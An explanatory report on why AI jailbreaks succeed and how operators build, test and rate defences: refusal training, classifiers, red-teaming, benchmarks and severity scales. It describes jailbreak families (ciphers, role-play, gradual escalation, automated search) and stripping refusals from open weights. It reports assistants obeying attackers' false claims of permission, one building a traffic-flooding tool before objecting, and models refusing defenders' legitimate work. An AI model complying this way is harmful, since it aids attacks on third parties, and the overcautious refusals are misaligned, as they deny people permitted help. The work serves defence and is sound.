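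Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals can conflict. If a novelist asks for a realistic burglary scene, training to follow instructions favours including details that safety training favours leaving out. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this problem "competing objectives". A jailbreaker exploits it by wording a harmful request so that refusing would go against the model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions.

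Wei and colleagues argued that building larger models would not resolve the conflict between safety and a model's other objectives, because the conflict comes from what developers reward. The training method they examined also penalised a model for moving too far from its original text predictions, so developers were balancing safety against staying close to those predictions even while they trained the model to refuse.

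### Refusal training covers less than the model can do

A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It may therefore be able to answer questions in a rare language or an unusual format in which it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues called this "mismatched generalization".

More capable models can have more gaps in their safeguards. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests as strings of characters, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 could read them, but refused them less reliably than requests in ordinary text.

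Training a model to resist one known technique doesn't protect it against others. In the same tests, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful role-play request, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless one. The researchers could still get it to answer all 32 of their main test requests using other techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports later evidence for the theory, from a model that resisted techniques used one at a time but not in combination.

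One remedy is to train a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes doing this with 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions. The researchers then tested the model on 100 new requests with the same kind of disguise, so the test doesn't measure how well the training works against other kinds.

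*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its label. Text that sounds as if it came from a trusted source can therefore influence a model as if it had. This helps to explain both prompt injections and some jailbreaks.

### Refusal can depend on the first few words

Refusals tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that one small model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without refusal training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers began each answer for it with "I apologize, but I cannot". Those five words had almost the same effect as refusal training, because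 text that opens with an apology seldom continues with instructions.

Refusal training seems to mainly change how a model begins its answers. Qi and colleagues compared models with and without this training word by word, and found that they differed greatly at the start of an answer but much less afterwards. If a model starts to comply with a harmful request, little in the training will stop it from continuing. Developers' training examples may be partly responsible, since people rarely write answers that begin to give harmful help and then stop.

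When Qi and colleagues added examples of that kind, the model resisted several types of attack better. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that the weakness persists, and proposes that a model explicitly assess each request before deciding whether to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal calculations still distinguish harmful from harmless answers deep into the text, so an operator could monitor them and stop an answer midway. Refusals may also depend on a single internal mechanism, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to have several, so that an attacker who disables one still faces the others.

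### A classifier only approximates the line

Classifiers can catch requests that the model itself fails to refuse, but they also learn from examples, so they can only estimate where the line between harmful and harmless lies. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that no such estimate is perfect. Better examples make it more accurate, but some harmful requests will still be classified as harmless. An operator can catch more of them by adding a safety margin, which also blocks some harmless requests.

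Classifiers also have to be fast and cheap to run because they check so many messages, so they are usually smaller than the model they protect. The model may therefore be able to decode a request that the classifier can't. Fairoze and colleagues demonstrated this with disguised requests. These got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). Wei and colleagues had argued in 2023 that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model itself.

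### Defenders and attackers ask the same questions

A security engineer who wants to repair a server may ask how to break into it in the same words as a thief. Even a perfect system could not tell the two requests apart from the text alone, because they differ only in who is asking and why.

Attackers can bypass safeguards with very little effort. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) examines chat logs and other files that attackers left behind. Most of the attackers claimed to have permission, and the models complied. In one case, an AI assistant objected to a bulk-email scheme because the recipients had not signed up. The operator claimed that they were former users of his own site, and the assistant withdrew its objection, although the names of the data files pointed to other companies. Attackers who leave their logs exposed may be less skilled than average, so the study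 probably underrepresents sophisticated methods.

The same uncertainty can make a model refuse to help a defender. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, its staff gave the attack data to leading commercial models and asked them to help reconstruct the attack. The models refused, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Hugging Face says it used a Chinese AI model instead (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

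Better training may not remove this problem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which an AI gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can read, and proves that helping the defender this way involves a fundamental trade-off. The result concerns public advice, so an operator may still be able to help defenders whose identity it has checked.

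### Families of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks use one or more of four methods. An attacker can present a harmful request as fiction, research or authorised work, or put it into a code, language or format that the safeguards handle less well than the model does. An attacker can also escalate gradually over a conversation so that no single message looks alarming, or use software to try many variations of a request and build on the ones that come closest to working.

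Escalation can succeed even if the model eventually refuses. In one log that Cisco Talos studied, an assistant repeatedly objected to helping a man who was flooding targets with internet traffic, but only after it had built him the basic tool.

Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they unblock. Suppose a dangerous project requires answers to 40 restricted questions, and an attacker needs five hours to find a narrow jailbreak for each, or 200 hours in total. A universal jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find would unblock all 40, and anyone who received a copy could use it immediately.

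Whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal is a matter of degree, since it may work on one request, on many requests in one field or across several fields. A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if the one answer it produces is dangerous enough. Anthropic described the jailbreak reported in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as "narrow, non-universal", but that did not establish how serious it was.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

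In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost when jailbroken, a loss they called the "jailbreak tax". It ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreaking technique.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduce performance much less in more capable models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks and compared each model's scores with and without them. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had been testing real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

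On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points), and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

Nineteen of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and much of the difference arose because the weaker models often could not decode it and so answered incorrectly. Performance also fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on tasks that required recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least on it.

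Jailbreaks may reduce performance even more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%, possibly because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time. A 7.7% loss would reduce its accuracy to about 83% per step and its chance of an error-free run to about 16%. But an attacker who can recognise a failed step can repeat it.

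The average drop in answer quality under jailbreaks doesn't show that a model is safe to release, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces quality the least. The strongest jailbreak in the study, found by automated search, lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. In a further test on Sonnet 4.5, versions of this jailbreak that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers any worse.

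Even when a jailbreak makes a strong model's answers worse, they can still be better than a weaker model's ordinary answers. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not assume a jailbreak reduces performance unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

The study covered only one company's models and rests on the assumption that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the results describe the quality of answers after a successful jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed. An attacker's skill also affects what they can do with a good answer. The novices in the Talos logs built partly working tools that they could not improve, while experts built highly effective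 ones.

### When the attacker holds the weights

An operator that runs a model on its own servers can add classifiers, monitor accounts and fix weaknesses after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. They can also study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

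Removing a model's refusals takes little work. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small adjustments. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another early experiment, in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a model ten times as large for less than $200.

Researchers have had limited success so far in making safeguards harder to remove. The best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Other methods are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that they have tended to hide it instead. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of these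 methods. Developers seldom publish results from such retraining tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported results from hostile retraining before release.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would not address the underlying problem, because many companies also let customers retrain closed models. Allowing this is a weakness, but those companies can inspect the training data and cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open weights also benefit defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help.

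The *Singapore Consensus* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A closed model's safeguards therefore mainly restrict access to abilities that open models don't have yet. An attacker who doesn't need those abilities can switch to an open model, as one person in the Talos logs did after a model refused. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers used mostly closed models. This doesn't establish what attackers in general prefer, because many of the logs came from tools built around closed models.

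### Whether perfect resistance is impossible

Several researchers argue that no safeguard can stop every jailbreak. In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. He built on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that a fixed set of mathematical rules always leaves gaps, and that adding rules to fill them leaves new ones. Similarly, a developer can block each jailbreak it discovers, but others will always remain. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, a paper at a leading AI conference in July 2026 reached a similar conclusion based on how models identify who is instructing them.

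Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result about filters that are much faster than the model they protect. They used time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computing to open. If the model has enough computing time to open a puzzle and the filter doesn't, the filter can't distinguish a harmful request hidden in the puzzle from a harmless one.

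This proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It shows only that some models can't be protected in this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they constructed may behave unnaturally. They reach a similar result for filters that check answers, but only where the harm is difficult to recognise. Both proofs concern filters without access to a model's internal signals, so they don't rule out defences that use those signals.

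The proofs also don't establish how hard a jailbreak is to find, which matters more to an operator than whether one exists. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The risk of a ban is about 5% after five failed attempts and almost 100% after 500. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and money. Vassilev recommends making jailbreaks too expensive for attackers by continually finding and repairing weaknesses, while limiting the damage from jailbreaks that succeed.

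Safeguards differ greatly in how much effort it takes to bypass them. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. By contrast, CNAS cites more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak, though a stronger automated search method appeared a month later. The tests were too different for an exact comparison, but a jailbreak that anyone can copy from the web is clearly more dangerous than one that takes experts weeks to find. The experts' jailbreak becomes just as dangerous if it leaks and the operator is slow to block it.

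## Building and testing defences against jailbreaks

Operators place several safeguards in a request's path, so a jailbreak has to get past all of them. Security staff call this layered defence, or defence in depth. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each slice can cover holes in the others.

### The layers a request meets

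An operator can first check the user, reserving its riskiest capabilities for people whose identity and work it has verified. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same split. Access checks keep unverified users away from the riskiest capabilities, but they don't stop a verified user with bad intentions or someone who steals a verified account. They also shut out honest people who can't prove what they do, such as students.

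An input classifier then reads the request and can block it if it is plainly harmful or uses a familiar disguise. The classifier will miss a request that looks innocent by itself or uses a disguise it can't decode.

The model's own refusal training is the next defence, and it may stop a disguised request that the classifier couldn't read. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who gets past the refusals still faces the classifiers, which run separately, and this can lead to arguments over what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, which Anthropic denied.

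An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. It can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. But if it checks only the answer, it may miss harmful content written in a code that makes sense only alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a classifier that checks the request and answer together.

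When a classifier flags a request, the operator can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. Fable 5 launched with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers keep sending requests to Opus 4.8. Honest users still get an answer, while attackers get no more help than the older model would have given. A fallback doesn't protect against harmful requests that the classifiers miss. Anthropic also tells users when it has blocked a request, which is fair to them but lets attackers know that their attempt to disguise a request has failed.

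Finally, staff and software can review an account's history, which may reveal a burst of blocked attempts or a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking requests. Review comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, and it requires records. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

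### How much protection the layers add together

If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and their failures were independent, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice, a disguised attack that gets past one classifier often gets past the next, so more get through.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 defences. A pair of input classifiers reduced successful attacks by 82.3%, and a pair of output classifiers reduced them by 83.7%. If the two pairs had failed independently, about 3% of the attacks that worked on an undefended model would have worked against all four classifiers. The actual figure was 5.4%, which is still much lower than with either pair alone.

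When Luo and Han put the same four classifiers around two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, successful attacks fell by 92.3% and 96.1%, but the classifiers also caused refusals of 8.0% and 7.2% of 250 harmless prompts. Those prompts came from a test of borderline cases, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Each attack was a single message, so the results may not hold for attacks that build up over a conversation.

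A second layer of defence helps more if it works differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues built a check that reads the protected model's internal calculations, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already done them. The errors of this check and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the check with a separate classifier gave the best protection.

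Anthropic's system runs the low-compute check on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to the separate classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anyone. In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

### Setting a classifier's threshold

A classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

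The operator first has to decide what it wants to block. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
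| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware | Allow, though some wrongful blocks will occur |

Prohibited requests are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual-use requests are part of a security professional's normal work, and the system owner's permission makes them legitimate.

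The line between high and low risk also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no widely available model could find, but let it find flaws that many models could. As competitors improve, requests should move from the second category to the third. An operator that never revises its categories will block more and more work for no benefit.

Much of the third category falls within the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. The margin catches harmful requests that score slightly lower than they should. It also makes weak jailbreaks less effective, since a jailbreak that lowers a request's score slightly may unblock only requests within the margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

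Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a drawback of tightening a classifier. After researchers reported a jailbreak and Anthropic suspended the model in June, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Why most blocks fall on harmless requests

As with software that screens for users in distress, most of a classifier's flags will be wrong if harmful requests are rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 990 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones.

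| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | About 50,000 | About 9.95 million |

Only about 2% of the blocks are correct. If the operator banned every user whose request the classifier blocked, nearly all the banned users would be innocent. Falling back to a weaker model is a more proportionate response to a single flag, with decisions about bans left to people who have read the account's history.

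Reducing wrongful flags increases the share of correct blocks far more than catching the last few harmful requests does. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, it would block about 5,000 of them, and roughly one block in six would be correct. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% instead would leave the share of correct blocks at about one in 50.

The ten missed requests could still matter more than all the wrongful blocks. On average, the classifier in the example blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, which many people would accept if the harmful requests concerned biological weapons. But an operator considering a lower threshold should look at the additional blocks, not the average. If a lower threshold would stop 995 harmful requests while blocking 100,000 harmless ones, it would block 50,000 more harmless requests to stop five more harmful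 ones, or 10,000 for each.

The operator can estimate wrongful flags by having experts read a sample of blocked requests. Missed harmful requests are harder to count because a random sample of 10,000 requests that the classifier let through would contain, on average, only 0.01 harmful ones. The operator therefore has to learn about misses mainly by attacking its own system.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

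Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the model launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Legitimate research can resemble weapons development. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

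On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, describing the harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

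People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Separate safeguards for professionals also make statistical sense, because a classifier can use a higher threshold for a group in which harmful requests are rarer.

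An operator can cut wrongful blocks by 85% by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the drop in fallbacks alone doesn't prove this. An operator that makes a similar change should run the same attacks against the old and new classifiers and compare how many get through.

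### Fixed benchmarks

The easiest way to test safeguards is to run the same collection of attacks against every model. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a draft benchmark that scores a model's safety on ordinary harmful requests and again under common jailbreaks. Across 39 text models, the average score was 19.81 percentage points lower under jailbreaks, so a good score on ordinary harmful requests is a poor guide to how safe a model is under attack.

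In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking AI models. They assembled a fixed collection of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. In July 2026 they tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of these blocks and 500 combinations designed by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

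| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the models is too large to be an artifact of the method, and an attacker who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok instead. About one in 16 random combinations was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with roughly three in four of the experts' combinations, so $58 probably overstates the cost to a skilled attacker.

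The zeros are harder to interpret because even when none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would mean more than 300,000 working attacks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

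Adaptive attacks are the main remaining problem for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful aims. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that used a fixed disguise, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. A benchmark containing only fixed attacks would have missed most of this risk.

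Fixed tests are still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against new models, a practice software engineers call regression testing. The results for Grok show why this is needed. Experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

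### Paying people to attack the system

People can invent attacks that no benchmark contains. An operator can hire specialists to red-team its system, or run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Specialists can work closely with the developer, while a bounty attracts a wider range of ideas.

To test the first version of its classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants tried to get a protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a technique that produced answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

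That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. This result is often quoted together with the 3,000 hours of human attack, but those attacks were on the earlier prototype.

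One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming mistake was letting through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this mistake, so testers should attack the complete service that customers will use.

The January 2026 version addressed the cost problem with the two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. After 30 hours, the testers found one serious weakness that worked on more than five of the questions.

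Those results are strong, but they leave some doubt about how much the classifiers had improved. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on an earlier design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average. They would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Different groups of testers may also differ in skill.

A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that other attackers find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers. Over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one complete success against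 them.

### Government testers and the time to a jailbreak

Government testers can get access that a developer would not give the public. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased prototypes, to models with some protections removed, and to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others individually. Testing safeguards this way shows whether the system depends on a single one. It may also let testers find a jailbreak faster than an outsider would, so the times they report may underestimate how long an attacker would need.

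AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known weakness. They took over seven hours with the second because they had to invent a new jailbreak. CNAS gives results for two later models, and the security company Penligent summarises the results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

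| Model | What AISI's testers found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–2025 | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Universal jailbreak | Within 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak for single exchanges, later extended to agents | Hours, then days |
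| GPT-5.6, before its 2026 launch | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing | Some within hours |

The rows don't form a trend, because they cover different fields and the testers' methods improved over the period. CNAS doesn't describe the Fable 5 jailbreak as universal, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal one.

GPT-5.6 did well on FAR.AI's leaderboard and badly in AISI's tests. This may be partly because, before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI had reported. But AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Resistance to fixed attacks is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to experts who can adapt.

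Protection can also vary greatly within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. If an operator advertises its longest jailbreak time, that figure may apply only to the field it has worked hardest to protect.

Operators cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The amount of effort developers had put into safeguards mattered most.

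In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The refusal rate is needed to interpret the robustness result, because a model that refused every request would also resist every jailbreak.

### What a low success rate can hide

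A developer may report that only 0.1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. If each attempt is independent, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Software can make 1,000 attempts quickly.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Some requests fail however often someone repeats them. Luo and Han sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to GPT-3.5, an old model, without any jailbreak. Within five tries, 46 of the requests succeeded. If every request had had the same chance on each try, practically all would have succeeded within 80 tries, but only 67 did. In such cases, the simple calculation that assumes independent attempts overstates the danger. It understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, because each attempt is then more likely to work than the last.

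The average can also hide which attempts succeed. A rate of 0.1% could mean that 1,000 techniques each work once in 1,000 tries, or that one always works and the other 999 never do. The second case is far more dangerous once an attacker finds the technique that works.

Developers also calculate the rate in different ways. Suppose testers try each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 20 of them succeed once each. The success rate is 2% if they count attempts and 20% if they count requests. Luo and Han recommend giving every type of attack a fixed number of tries and counting the requests that succeed at least once.

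The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is more informative than a success rate because it measures the effort an attacker has to make. But it depends on the experts' skill and access, and experts can do more in an hour as attack software improves. A cost in dollars makes automated attacks easier to compare, but FAR.AI's figures apply only to someone using its toolkit. Neither measure is very informative unless readers also know how wide a range of requests the jailbreak works on.

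A platform operator choosing a model can ask the developer what the least time was that experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in each field, what access they had and how many harmless requests the same safeguards blocked. It should then test its own service, because the instructions, tools and classifiers it adds may change those results. A small operator that can't afford weeks of expert red-teaming can still run a public benchmark before each release and pay for a few days of red-teaming in the field where its users could do the most harm.

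## Rating and answering a reported jailbreak

Operators often hear about a jailbreak from someone outside the company, such as a researcher, a customer or a government tester. They must then quickly decide how dangerous it is and how much of the service to restrict. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply over one report that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks.

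### From the report to the public notice

The steps below combine the process CNAS proposes for the US government, commitments Anthropic made after the June dispute, and common practice in software security.

1. Receive the report. The operator needs a published address that someone watches at all hours. Anthropic is creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock. Staff should confirm receipt and ask for the exact prompts, the model version and the number of attempts it took.
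2. Reproduce the jailbreak. A model's answers vary, so a few failed attempts prove little. A technique that works one time in ten will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Staff should also try variants of the technique and other kinds of request to find out how much it unblocks.
3. Compare the result with what attackers can already get. Staff give the same task to weaker models and ordinary security tools. They shouldn't give the weaker model hints, such as showing it only the faulty lines of a program, because that would make it look more capable than it is.
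4. Rate the severity on a written scale, and record the date and the tools used for comparison.
5. Contain the danger until a fix is ready. The operator can suspend accounts that use the technique, send a whole category of requests to a weaker model, limit that category to verified users or, in the worst case, withdraw the model. If the first evidence points to serious harm, containment should come before the rating.
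6. Fix the weakness, often by retraining a classifier on examples of the technique and its variants.
7. Test the fix on the reported technique, on variants left out of the training and on harmless requests. The person who reported the jailbreak should have a chance to break the new version.
8. Tell those affected. The technique may also work on other developers' models, so those developers need to know, as do business customers and, in serious cases, the government. The operator should also search its records for anyone who used the jailbreak before the fix, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.
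9. Disclose what failed, how severe it was and how long the repair took, but leave out the working prompts. The law may set its own deadlines for reporting some incidents.

An operator that runs another company's model can do most of this itself, but it can't retrain a closed model to refuse. It should agree with the developer in advance on whom to call and how soon to expect an answer.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

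The fourth step is difficult because the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

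An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, already give the same help | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it |
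| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

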